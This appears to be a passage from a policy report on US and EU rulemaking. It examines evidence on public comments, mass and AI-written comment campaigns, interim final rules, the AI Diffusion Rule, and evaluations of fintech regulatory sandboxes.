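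Nobody has measured directly how much these early contacts change. Researchers measure the effect of comments by comparing the proposal with the final rule, but there is usually no public draft from before the proposal to compare it with. The indirect evidence suggests a large effect. Libgober's research on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, suggests that meetings may have more influence than written comments. The EPA's habit of rejecting industry's formal comments is harder to interpret. Its staff may have been resisting industry, or, before publishing the proposal, they may have already conceded everything they were willing to.

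The FCC often uses an alternative to private early contact. It opens a proceeding with questions, then settles some of them in partial rules while it asks for more comments on the others. Of 3,408 rules it issued between 1990 and 2007, only 390 began with a notice that contained the text of a proposed rule. Wagner and colleagues favour this approach because outsiders can take part before the agency has committed itself. But participants complained to Congress's auditors that open questions attract many comments on matters that turn out to be irrelevant, and critics argue that a process with no clear end favours firms that can afford to keep lobbying. A notice made up only of questions also gives engineers no wording to test, so it can supplement a published draft but not replace one.

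### Technical comments and mass campaigns

A mass comment campaign is a set of identical or nearly identical comments, usually organised by an advocacy group that supplies the text. *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, 2019) describes a study by Balla and colleagues of about 1,000 campaigns on 21 EPA rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. The average campaign letter had 223 words. Campaigns gathered a mean of 10,487 submissions but a median of 408, so a few very large campaigns produced most of the submissions.

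The researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organisations had written themselves. The EPA acknowledged 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the organisations' comments. On average, it cited each organisation's comment 14 times and each campaign three times. The researchers also compared what people had asked for with what changed on five points: who the rule covered, which substances it covered, what outcomes it required, when firms had to comply, and how they had to monitor and report. Organisations' requests matched the changes 42 percent of the time, and campaigns' requests matched them 26 percent of the time.

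Technical arguments probably do more to change rules than large numbers of comments, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Most campaigns by supporters of regulation asked for stricter rules, while the regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines. If the EPA finds it easier to grant a later deadline than a stricter limit, the companies would do better even without technical arguments. Campaigns may also have focused on disputes that advocates were most likely to lose. An advocacy group can send a detailed legal comment and run a campaign on the same rule, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

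Campaigns can also have effects beyond the text of the rule. They recruit supporters and attract the attention of members of Congress, who can put pressure on the agency. Officials sometimes cite comment counts too. In 2015 the head of the EPA told Congress that 87.1 percent of more than a million comments supported its rule on which waters federal law protects. Such counts may be politically useful, but the people who answer a campaign are not a representative sample of the public, and counting signatures doesn't help an agency find drafting errors.

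The two kinds of comment serve different purposes in a consultation. A few knowledgeable people can answer a question such as "Would this test method work on your equipment?" A question such as "How much delay should we accept for better privacy?" is partly about values, so a representative survey would answer it better than either kind of comment.

### The length of the comment period and reply rounds

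The figures in *Deliberative Rulemaking* suggest much longer comment periods than the median of 32 days that Balla found across the government. The medians, apparently in days, are 61 for the EPA's chemical tests, 56 for the FCC, 83 for OSHA's health standards and 101 for its safety standards. The means are several times higher because agencies sometimes extended or reopened a period for years. The two studies differ partly because Balla recorded the announced lengths for all sorts of notices, while the later study covered completed rules and included extensions.

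OSHA's safety standards had the longest comment periods, the most issues and some of the most diverse commenters. They were also the only group of rules in which the agency accepted most of the comments, nearly two for every one it rejected. The extra time may have produced better comments, or OSHA officials may have accepted more because they knew less about scaffolding and masonry than the companies did. A selection effect is also likely, since the political scientist Rachel Potter, cited by Wagner and colleagues, found that agencies extended the deadline when they expected political opposition. None of these studies compares similar rules that got different periods for unrelated reasons, so they can't show whether 60 days is better than 30.

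Facts can also go out of date while a rule is pending, and Balla recommended supplementary notices when they do. OSHA similarly reopened the record on its formaldehyde rule for one month when new data on cancer and exposure appeared, and it received 17 responses. For a fast-moving subject, a short first round of comments and a targeted second one may be more useful than a single long round, because participants in the second can react to what has changed. No study here tests this inference.

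Reply rounds, in which commenters respond to each other's comments, should expose weak claims. The FCC uses them routinely, and its rules raised far fewer issues than OSHA's. Wagner and colleagues suggest that commenters are less likely to raise every conceivable objection if a competitor will read their comments and reply. But the FCC also split its projects into smaller rules, which raise fewer issues with or without a reply round.

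Replies are worthwhile in FCC proceedings because businesses often want opposite things. When the FCC chose a model for predicting the strength of television signals, broadcasters and satellite companies each had money at stake and the expertise to check the other's assumptions. A reply round on the EPA's test rules would probably have produced no replies or only agreement, as in the small FCC fee case that Balla followed. More than half of the FCC's private contacts took place after the comment period, when a group that had the resources for only one submission had already made it.

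OSHA has the most extensive consultation process. It holds public hearings where participants can cross-examine each other's witnesses, then takes another round of written evidence. Its asbestos hearing lasted three weeks, and the record reached about 55,000 pages. Still, companies and unions challenge nearly every health standard in court. Wagner and colleagues suggest OSHA may be an agency that "deliberates so thoroughly that it accomplishes very little". If workers are breathing asbestos while OSHA deliberates, a more careful rule can easily do less good than a rougher one that applies years earlier.

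### Comments written and read by software

Fake comments were a problem before language models became capable. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million supporting repeal, and one college student produced more than 7 million opposing it.

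In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, had an early language model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted them through the federal website. They made up more than half of the comments received. People he tested did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human comments. He then informed the officials and withdrew the comments. The experiment showed that fake comments could get in, but it could not show whether they would have changed the decision, because he withdrew them.

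If the results on mass campaigns carry over to AI-written comments, another million short letters should have little direct effect on the text of a rule. But long technical comments were expensive to produce until recently, so an agency could treat length and detail as a rough sign that the writer knew the subject. Current language models can produce a polished legal and technical critique in minutes. That could help the groups that took no part in 31 of the EPA's 38 test rules, since the cost of understanding a technical proposal was a large part of what kept them out. However, a firm that wants delay could use the same tools to raise hundreds of plausible objections, and courts expect the agency to answer every well-supported one. Even before these tools existed, OSHA once had to deal with more than 200 issues on a single rule.

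The best comments were valuable because they drew on facts the agency didn't have, such as measurements from a particular factory, and language models can't supply access to those facts. Agencies could ask commenters to attach data and say how they got it. This would help more than trying to detect comments written with software, which a small organisation may have good reasons to use.

Many agencies already pay contractors to sort and summarise large dockets, so it is fairer to compare an AI system with those contractors than with an expert who reads everything. Grouping duplicates is easy, but a summary organised by how often people make a point can miss the one comment that identifies a real fault. An agency could test for this on old dockets by checking whether the software picks out the comments that led officials to change the rule. The test would wrongly count good comments that officials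 ignored as unimportant. Adding a few planted errors with known answers would make it stricter.

### Whether the rules got better

None of the studies above measures whether a final rule reduced harm more than the proposal would have, or did so at lower cost. Their usual measures can also mislead. For example, the EPA might delete a monitoring requirement because a company says the instrument doesn't work at high temperatures. If the company is right, the public has lost nothing, but a coder would still record a weaker rule and a win for industry, just as they would if the company were wrong.

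Individual cases show that comments can fix mistakes in proposed rules. OSHA proposed to let builders attach loads such as scaffolding to partly finished structures if the project's engineer or architect approved. Expert witnesses told the agency that neither was likely to consider the structural loads. OSHA changed the rule to require approval from a person qualified in structural design. Nobody counted the accidents this prevented, but the change seems like a clear improvement.

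Comments can also make a rule worse. The FCC once tried to satisfy every side in a dispute over who could own television rerun rights. A federal appeals court threw out the rule, and Judge Richard Posner wrote of "unprincipled compromises of Rube Goldberg complexity". On the measures these studies use, the consultation would look successful because many groups took part and many got something they wanted.

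The closest thing to a measure of quality is how often agencies later had to revise their rules. In an earlier study of the same three programmes, Wagner and her co-authors found that the EPA had revised every one of its chemical test rules, and that the EPA's and OSHA's revisions were, if anything, more extensive than the FCC's. This could be because the FCC avoids errors by settling a few questions at a time, or because it makes its corrections in the next partial rule. The EPA's revisions generally followed pressure from the companies it regulated, so some may have introduced mistakes.

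An agency could run a better test fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign comment periods of 30 or 60 days to a few hundred routine proposals, then ask engineers who don't know the length of each period to compare the proposed and final versions for errors. It could also follow the rules for several years and record the faults that came to light, including those nobody corrected. The results might not apply well to controversial rules, but they would give the first direct estimate of how much an extra month of consultation improves a rule.

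## Rules issued quickly and corrected afterwards

Agencies sometimes publish a binding rule without consulting first and ask for comments later, if at all. This makes sense when delay would do harm and mistakes are easy to fix, provided someone does fix them.

### Good cause and interim final rules

*Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, describes how US agencies use the good-cause exception in the Administrative Procedure Act to issue rules without first proposing them. An agency may call a proposal "impracticable" if Congress has set a deadline that leaves no time for one, "unnecessary" if the rule makes a technical correction, and "contrary to the public interest" in an emergency. It must briefly state its reasons in the rule. Congress can also order an agency to skip the proposal, and the Act exempts rules on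 military and foreign affairs.

GAO explains that an agency has no duty to answer comments on an interim final rule, as it would on a proposal. With a direct final rule, an agency announces a change that it expects nobody to oppose, and the change takes effect some months later unless somebody objects. The EPA withdrew one such rule on cleaning solvents after two objections from industry. The agency sometimes publishes a matching proposal on the same day, so that if somebody objects, the rule can move into the ordinary procedure without staff having to start again.

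An objector can stop a direct final rule before it takes effect, but an interim final rule is already in force, so the objector has to persuade officials to change it.

### How often agencies answer late comments

GAO drew a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies had published no proposal for about 35 percent of major rules (mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) and about 44 percent of minor rules, or roughly 200 major rules and 13,000 minor ones. Agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of the major rules without a proposal and 61 percent of the minor ones. In 1997, they had published no proposal for 11 of 61 major rules, or 18 percent.

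GAO reviewed 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first proposing them, including every such rule from 2007 to 2010. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them. For 26 of the 77, they had neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule by the end of June 2012. One of the 26, which defined a pre-existing condition for the 2010 health care law, had drawn 4,627 comments. Agencies therefore asked for comments and followed up on only 51 of the 123 rules, about 41 percent.

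Agencies may have supplied some of the missing answers later, since they had as little as eighteen months to respond on the newest rules. Congress is also partly responsible. For 84 of the 123 rules, the agency cited a statute that ordered or allowed it to skip the proposal, dictated the content, or set too tight a deadline.

GAO found that when agencies did respond, they often improved their rules. Selection probably explains some of this, because an agency that receives a convincing objection has more reason to reopen the rule. GAO recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond. The budget office doubted that guidance would help much, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

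In the earlier example, acting now was better than waiting a year only if a wrong rule could be corrected within 1.25 years. Suppose the agency corrects two thirds of its wrong rules after one year but leaves the other third uncorrected for six years. The average correction then takes about 2.7 years, and the expected harm from acting now is almost 11 units, against 5 from waiting. The six years are invented, but long delays in correcting a minority of rules can easily outweigh the time saved on the rest.

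### Whether comments after the fact are a substitute

Hickman and Thomson (2016), in *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*, examined how courts treat rules that agencies opened to comment only after issuing them. A court may uphold such a rule if officials kept an open mind when the comments came in, or if skipping the proposal was a harmless error. Hickman and Thomson called the case law a "muddle" and thought it likely that a significant share of the rules issued without prior comment did not qualify for any exemption.

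The main doubt about comments taken after a rule is issued is that officials have already committed themselves. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, compares this to writing: people are less likely to take suggestions on a final draft than on a rough one. Agencies rarely change a rule's central policy even when they consult on a proposal, so they are unlikely to be more flexible afterwards.

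People who comment after a rule takes effect have also changed their positions. If the camera rule had taken effect immediately, large makers would already have bought equipment to print a different password on each unit. Some might then oppose a cheaper method because it would help competitors who hadn't bought the equipment.

In *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, Bagley (2017) argued that striking down a rule is often too harsh a remedy when an agency skipped public comment because it believed the rule was exempt. He wanted courts to ask first whether the omission had harmed the challengers. One of his examples was a set of immigration measures under President Obama. Bagley thought the missing procedure had not harmed the states that challenged them, partly because they had learned what was coming from leaks to the media. In *Against Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, Walker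 (2017) opposed replacing courts' ordinary practice of sending a defective rule back to the agency.

Leaks are a poor substitute for a proposal because they seldom include the exact wording and only people who follow the subject closely will hear about them. But Bagley has a point about the remedy, because if a court strikes down a useful safety rule over a procedural mistake, the public loses its protection while the agency starts again.

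In 2020 the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to rely on comments collected after a rule takes effect. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania*, a case about employers' duty to cover contraception, it held that an interim final rule could serve as the required notice for the final rule that followed. It also declined to test whether officials had kept an open mind, so agencies no longer have to prove that the comments could have changed their minds. They must still answer significant comments when they issue the final rule. The Court did not decide whether the agencies had good cause to issue the interim rules before taking comments.

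The advantage of late comments is that firms have already tried to comply, so they can report what went wrong instead of predicting it. A second round of comments is therefore valuable even after a full consultation, but it doesn't help people whom a mistake has already harmed.

### What prompts revisions, and who gains

*Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) traced 183 rules after the EPA, OSHA and the FCC finalized them. The agencies revised 73 percent of the rules at least once and published 462 revisions in total, about 2.5 for each original rule.

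| Programme | Original rules | Revised at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPA air toxics | 81 | 67 |
| EPA chemical tests | 21 | 21 |
| OSHA workplace standards | 40 | 22 |
| FCC broadcasting | 41 | 23 |

The number of revisions is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. One OSHA correction changed "of" to "or" in a table heading. Another changed "should" to "shall" in a construction standard, which seems to have turned advice into a legal duty. OSHA described both changes as fixing technical errors.

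The researchers relied on the agency's published explanation to identify what prompted each revision. Most often, the agency mentioned no outside prompting. The next most common explanations were informal pressure from interest groups and formal petitions. Formal reviews ordered by the President or Congress accounted for less than 1 percent. Agencies have reasons not to mention political pressure, so the true share of revisions with outside causes is probably higher. Agencies also rarely cited courts, but courts prompted at least some of the revisions in four of the six OSHA and FCC rules that the researchers studied in depth.

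The tiny share from formal reviews suggests that review clauses are an unreliable way to catch mistakes. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2014), agencies likewise reported that reviews they had chosen to do led to changes more often than mandatory ones. This is partly to be expected, because officials choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty. A mandatory review may also be worth doing even if it finds nothing wrong.

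Regulated companies were among the main forces behind revisions. Nearly three quarters of the revisions to the EPA's chemical test rules recorded agreements the agency had already negotiated with manufacturers. The EPA often published only the new wording, without the old text or a reason for the change. Only a third of revisions across all programmes went through notice-and-comment, so the groups the rules were meant to protect often had no chance to object.

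Wagner and colleagues didn't measure what each side gained overall, so the evidence comes from their case studies. In the cleaning-solvents rule, a decade of extensions and exemptions mostly favoured industry. OSHA issued seven stays of the hazard-communication part of its formaldehyde standard between December 1988 and August 1991. Each stay may have looked minor at the time, but Wagner and colleagues say the delays arguably left workers without information the law meant them to have about a carcinogen. Some corrections did make rules stricter, as when OSHA removed the option of disposable respirators from an asbestos standard.

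The FCC's revisions were more balanced. In nearly two thirds of the cases where petitions led it to revise a rule without notice-and-comment, it had heard from several groups that seemed to disagree. Rival companies could check each other, as they could in the FCC's reply rounds.

The figures also allow a rough test of whether hurried rules need more correction. The EPA, which had court-enforceable deadlines in both programmes, revised 88 of its 102 rules. OSHA and the FCC, which mostly had no deadlines, revised 45 of 81. This fits the idea that haste causes errors, but the EPA's rules were also more technical and faced steadier pressure from industry. The air-toxics rules weren't especially quick either. In an earlier study of that programme, Wagner and two co-authors found that the EPA took four years on average just to reach the proposal.

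Agencies can also plan for correction when they write a rule. Wagner and colleagues describe how in 2002 the Mine Safety and Health Administration banned high-voltage versions of a type of coal-mining machine but let operators ask for exceptions. After reviewing 52 requests, the agency replaced the ban in 2010 with general conditions for using the machines. The requests gave it evidence about real mines before it loosened the rule for everyone. The process took eight years, which would be far too slow for most rules about AI models.

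### Does procedure slow agencies down?

The case for skipping consultation is stronger if the normal procedure is very slow. Many administrative lawyers believe it is, and use the word "ossification" for the idea that court rulings, required analyses and White House review have made rulemaking so laborious that agencies avoid it. The standard example is OSHA, which a separate GAO review found took more than seven years on average to develop the standards it issued between 1981 and 2010.

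Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this idea twice. If the added procedures had a large effect, agencies should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over each one. In a 2010 study of federal rules since the 1980s, they found that procedural requirements did not seriously interfere with agencies' ability to act, or in most cases to act on time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, when courts and presidents added most of these requirements, and found only weak evidence of a serious slowdown.

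Pierce replied that ossification was real, and that a study dominated by routine rules would miss it because the delays affect the costly and controversial rules. The Yackees also measured speed only from the proposal onward, which leaves out the longer stage before the proposal, and their data don't include rules that an agency never attempted.

Both sides are probably right about different rules. Most rules get through the procedure without much trouble, and a few important ones take many years. The 462 revisions show that agencies can change their rules often. But agencies made two thirds of those changes without the full procedure, which is also what one would expect if it were a burden, so the revisions don't settle the argument.

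A 60-day comment period is a small part of the several years it takes to make a new AI rule, so cutting it saves little time unless officials also spend less time preparing the proposal and answering comments.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world and sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced few limits, most other countries faced caps, and countries under an arms embargo, such as China, remained largely cut off. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed AI models.

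The bureau did not need good cause to skip notice-and-comment, because Congress has exempted export controls from that process. It still invited comments for 120 days. The rule took effect on 13 January, a week before a new president took office, but exporters did not have to follow most of it until 15 May. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, complained that the government had drafted it in secret.

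On 13 May, two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

If the rule was a mistake, it was corrected unusually quickly, and because of the four-month lead time, exporters never had to comply with its main requirements. But the comments can't have been decisive, because the comment period was still open when the rule was dropped. The new administration disagreed with its predecessor's policy and would probably have dropped an ordinary proposal too. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the interim final rule process corrects mistakes.

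Correction also had drawbacks. Companies planning data centres abroad had to prepare for caps that never applied, and those that waited to prepare did better than those that started early. If the rule was right, withdrawing it may have done lasting harm, since the US can't easily recover chips once they have left the country.

A common reason for issuing export controls without a proposal is that advance notice lets buyers stock up. In this case, the lead time gave them four months to do so anyway. The bureau could have published a proposal in January and still applied the main duties by mid-May, although it would have had very little time to read the comments.

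### Urgent proposals in the European Union

The European Commission can't put a law into force by itself and ask for comments later, but it can shorten the preparation. The Ombudsman's finding of maladministration in November 2025 covered three cases and four proposals: the farm-policy amendment, two proposals on migrant smuggling, and one that would reduce companies' duties to check their suppliers for harm to people and the environment.

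The Commission presented the supplier proposal on 26 February 2025 in a package called Omnibus I, and later used the same format to propose postponing parts of the AI Act. Commission departments normally get at least ten working days to comment on a draft, or 48 hours in urgent cases. For Omnibus I they got less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening. The Commission answered that it had held an extra technical meeting on the Saturday morning and that every department had commented in time. The European Ombudsman found no record of why the haste was necessary, and doubted that all the departments could have given meaningful input.

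The Commission's best argument was that demanding duties were about to apply, so companies needed to know quickly whether those duties would change. For evidence, it relied partly on the impact assessment for the original law, which had supported broad duties. The complainants made the good point that if circumstances had changed enough to justify narrower duties, the assessment needed updating. The Ombudsman left legislators to judge the quality of the evidence, but she found that most participants invited to the main meetings in February 2025 represented industry.

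The smuggling proposals show how hard it is to judge urgency in advance. The Commission presented them in November 2023 without an impact assessment, and the legislators had still not adopted them two years later. A standard 12-week consultation would have added little to that delay. The Commission could not have known how long the legislators would take, but it could have consulted the public during the negotiations.

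In its February 2026 reply, the Commission maintained that all the proposals had been objectively urgent. It promised to record and explain future exceptions, and to try to publish the supporting evidence within three months of each proposal. The three-month limit already existed, and the Commission had missed it in the farm and smuggling cases. In April it added that a call for evidence would be the main form of consultation on urgent proposals.

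The European Ombudsman raised several doubts when she closed the cases in June 2026. A call for evidence comes before the Commission has worked out its preferred options, so outsiders can't test them. The promise to keep records seemed to cover only requests from departments, but in these cases the instructions had come from the top. Three months may be too late, because legislators can finish an urgent law sooner, as they did with the farm amendment. She decided to wait for the Commission's revised rules and for any new complaints. An ombudsman can only make recommendations, so the finding of maladministration did not affect the farm amendment, which had been law for two years by then.

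## Evaluations of fintech sandboxes and the first AI sandboxes

An interim final rule can bind everyone before officials have seen it work. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, a few firms try a product on a limited number of customers while the regulator watches, often with some rules relaxed. This resembles the capped trial in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, except that firms volunteer and their competitors don't have to wait for the results.

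Most of the evidence comes from fintech, the use of new technology in financial services. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox to applications in June 2016. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*).

### How a test at the FCA works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the sandbox's first year. Firms can apply to join one of two groups each year. An applicant must show that it provides or supports financial services in the UK, that its product is new and would benefit consumers, that it needs the sandbox, and that it is ready to start.

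Each successful applicant gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains which rules apply. The FCA can waive a rule, give individual guidance, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. The tool it used most often in the first year was restricted authorisation, which licensed start-ups to do regulated business only up to the volumes in their test plan.

The firm and the FCA then agree on safeguards. Every firm needs an exit plan for shutting the test down at any point with little harm to customers. Other safeguards depend on the product. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee refunds if the money was lost. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend them 95 percent of its value, and it had to hold extra capital in case it couldn't sell. Firms that offered automated financial advice usually had qualified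 advisers check it. In one test, customers received the software's report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that an adviser had approved it.

The test lasts up to six months. The firm then sends the FCA a final report on the results and its next steps, and leaves the sandbox.

### What the FCA counted

The first two groups drew 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50 firms, and 41 had tested or were testing by October 2017. The other nine could not go ahead for reasons such as failing to secure a partner.

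In the first group, 75 percent of the accepted firms completed their tests. About 90 percent of those that finished were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40 percent received investment during or after the test. About a third of the firms that tested made significant changes to their business model before launching.

The 90 percent figure excludes firms that did not finish testing. Only about two thirds of all firms accepted into the first group both completed a test and moved towards a launch. Neither figure is compared with results for similar firms outside the sandbox. The FCA chose firms with a new product that was ready to test, and many of them would probably have launched anyway.

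The changes in business models are more interesting, since changing a product costs a firm less before launch than after. But many firms used the sandbox to find out what customers would pay, so a change of business model may have had nothing to do with safety. The one firm that used its exit plan did so because too few customers signed up.

The FCA reported that every test had kept to its standard safeguards. It gave no count of customers' losses or complaints, which would have shown whether the safeguards worked.

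Some individual tests produced better evidence. A large firm and a fintech company offered a savings tool to customers, who saved significantly more than a comparable group without it. Another firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm's best rates were 5 to 50 percent cheaper than the best alternative. The FCA didn't publish the number of customers or the names of the firms, so outsiders can't check these results.

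The tests also exposed problems that firms might have found hard to prove in a written comment. Banks seemed to be refusing accounts to whole categories of applicants. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the entry requirements for insurers, even for a small trial. The FCA thought it was too early to judge the sandbox's effect on competition.

### Whether participants raised more money

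Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, made the first independent estimate of how the sandbox affected the firms in it, using differences in when firms entered. If one firm enters at the start of 2017 and another at the start of 2018, only the first is in the sandbox during 2017. Because the FCA eventually accepts both, comparing how their fundraising changes during that year removes any fixed difference between firms that get in and firms that don't.

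The economists had data on capital raised by UK fintech firms from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, their VoxEU summary of the 2020 version of the study, reports that after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 percent more capital than firms that entered later, or about $700,000 more over two years. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by about half, from 6.1 to 9.2 percent. A revised version of the working paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), also drew on a large group of similar firms that never joined. The published article adds that participants were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

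Staggered entry doesn't remove selection effects that change over time. The FCA requires applicants to be ready to test, and firms with nearly finished products are also likely to be looking for investors. Fundraising could therefore rise just after entry even if the sandbox had no effect. The VoxEU column shows a sharp jump in fundraising around the date of entry, so gradual growth is an unlikely explanation, but firms could still have timed their applications to fit planned funding rounds.

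Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged that admission could also reassure investors by acting as a stamp of approval. The scheme would then still be responsible for the extra money, but through selection rather than testing, and the effect would shrink if the FCA admitted nearly everyone.

They did find some signs that the help itself mattered. Chief executives with a background in financial law gained less from entry, as one would expect if case officers' advice was part of the benefit. The effect was also larger for small and young firms, and new and foreign investors became more common. The last two findings fit either explanation, because official endorsement is most useful to a firm that investors know little about.

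Hellmann and colleagues tried to determine whether the sandbox helped companies do better or selected companies that were already better. They compared sandbox companies with similar companies outside, and compared the sandbox companies' performance before and after entry. They matched 46 sandbox companies with 46 others from the same industry and founding year, and used 38 pairs for the fundraising comparison. The sandbox companies averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 for the others, and raised capital in 17 percent of quarters, compared with 13 percent. But they didn't grow significantly faster or raise money significantly more often after entry. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the sandbox mostly selects better companies.

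The small samples weaken that conclusion. The main estimate is that entry lowered the chance of raising capital in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points, but the reported uncertainty gives a 95 percent range from about 8 points lower to 6 points higher. The 3-point increase that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The comparison group was also demanding, because the matched companies came from a database of high-growth start-ups, which a company can enter by attracting investment.

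In the version published in 2024, Hellmann and colleagues used methods that allow the effect to vary, and again found no statistically significant overall effect on fundraising. Sandbox firms did better than other start-ups, but it is still unclear how much the sandbox contributed.

### Effects on firms outside the sandbox

Hellmann and colleagues also studied other start-ups in the same industries as the sandbox participants, because a publicly funded sandbox would be hard to defend if it helped only its participants. For each quarter from 2015 to 2020, they counted new high-growth companies in 23 industries and companies raising money in 18. When a firm entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more existing ones raised money after a year.

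One possible reason is that competitors can copy a solution the regulator has already accepted. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy small stakes in start-ups. The platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone planning a similar platform then knew the FCA would probably accept the same method.

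This is the most encouraging result for sandboxes as a way to improve regulation, but it is uncertain. An industry that is about to boom will attract both sandbox applicants and other start-ups, even if the sandbox has no effect. To check for this, the researchers looked at the four quarters before each entry as well as the four after. But testing that many quarters makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The result for new companies after two quarters is the strongest, and the one for fundraising is weaker.

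If the spillovers are real, they also affect the 15 percent estimate from Cornelli and colleagues, who compared participants with firms that had not yet entered the sandbox. Some of those firms may already have been benefiting from other firms' tests, in which case the estimate would be too low. If investors instead moved money away from firms outside the sandbox, it would be too high.

### Whether regulators learned anything

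Funding doesn't show whether the rules improved. Suppose the camera rule requires a password on every unit, and one maker wants owners to pair the camera with their phone instead. The agency lets it try this in 500 homes. If pairing turns out to be safer, the agency can change the rule for everyone, but if it only lets that maker continue, the rule is unchanged and one firm has permission that the others don't.

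The best evidence on this is a 2019 survey by the World Bank and CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial services for poor people. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports that they approached regulators in almost 50 countries and received 28 replies. Eighty percent of respondents said that learning about innovations was a main reason for starting a sandbox. Half reported changing rules in connection with sandbox tests and similar initiatives, in areas such as crowdfunding, electronic money and cloud computing.

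CGAP then checked public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little sign that the programmes had led to formal rule changes. The survey's wording may explain part of the gap, because "similar initiatives" could include almost any contact with fintech firms. Regulators who were proud of their sandboxes may also have been more likely to reply. CGAP's explanations were more generous: officials may have changed how they interpret existing rules, or formal changes may take longer to appear. Both are plausible, but firms outside the sandbox don't benefit until the regulator publishes its new interpretation or changes the rules.

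The FCA's 2017 report has the same weakness. In it, the FCA promised to use the lessons in policymaking but did not name any rule it had changed as a result of a test.

Sandboxes also attract few firms. In the CGAP survey, they received 13 applications on average, compared with 170 for innovation hubs, where firms can ask a regulator questions without running a test. A hub therefore gives officials a better overview of the market, but it doesn't give them data on what happened to customers, which is the main thing a live test can add.

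Before a sandbox test starts, a regulator could name the rule it doubts and the result that would persuade it to change that rule. The public could then see whether the regulator acted on what it found. CGAP suggested a similar approach, a thematic sandbox built around one regulatory barrier.

### Criticism of sandboxes and the replies

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen reviewed the first decade of sandboxes and found little support for extending the model to AI. She pointed out that the existing studies measure funding, survival and patents, which benefit the firms, but not whether the products were good for anyone else. Cornelli and colleagues similarly cautioned that their results did not establish an overall gain in welfare.

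Allen also doubts that sandboxes teach regulators the right things. Firms that designed their products to comply with existing law have no need to apply, and firms that claim the law doesn't cover them won't apply either, so regulators learn from an unusual group. They also get most of their information from the firms, and an agency that has chosen a firm and supported it for months may start to want it to succeed. She expects such an agency to be slower to share bad news with other regulators.

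Her best example comes from law professor Doug Sarro's research on crypto trading platforms in Canada. Provincial securities regulators gave the platforms tailored conditions in a sandbox, on the usual assumption that firms would follow the full rules once they left. Instead, the regulators kept using the sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after they had officially left. Sarro also found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from traditional securities, or if it had already harmed consumers enough to draw public attention. A sandbox is supposed to reveal unfamiliar risks before they cause that much harm.

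Keeping tailored conditions after a test can be reasonable if the permanent rules don't fit the product, since full compliance may be pointless or impossible. But this makes the temporary conditions permanent in practice, without the consultation a permanent rule would have had.

Another objection is that sandboxes need a lot of resources. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser on financial inclusion and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs, and the report concluded that regulators could settle most questions without a live test. Cross-border schemes have struggled even more. When 38 firms applied to an international network of financial regulators for joint tests in several countries, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

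Part of Allen's case against AI sandboxes is outdated. She argued that generative AI offers the public little, citing failures of 2024 models, such as one that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Current models are far more capable. But her points about who volunteers and who supplies the information don't depend on how good the technology is. More capable systems may even make officials more dependent on what developers tell them.

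Supporters of sandboxes reply that the alternative is worse. The legal scholar Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, wrote in 2023 that AI legislation was slow to adopt and would be very hard to update, while officials could adjust a sandbox quickly. He also argued that testing in a controlled setting protects consumers by finding risks early. The CGAP survey gives that some support, since almost 70 percent of the regulators with sandboxes had put consumer safeguards in place.

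Capture is also a risk without sandboxes, since an agency may hear mostly from industry before it proposes a rule, as the Environmental Protection Agency did on toxic air pollutants. A sandbox could at least replace some of industry's predictions with measurements, provided someone outside the agency can see them.

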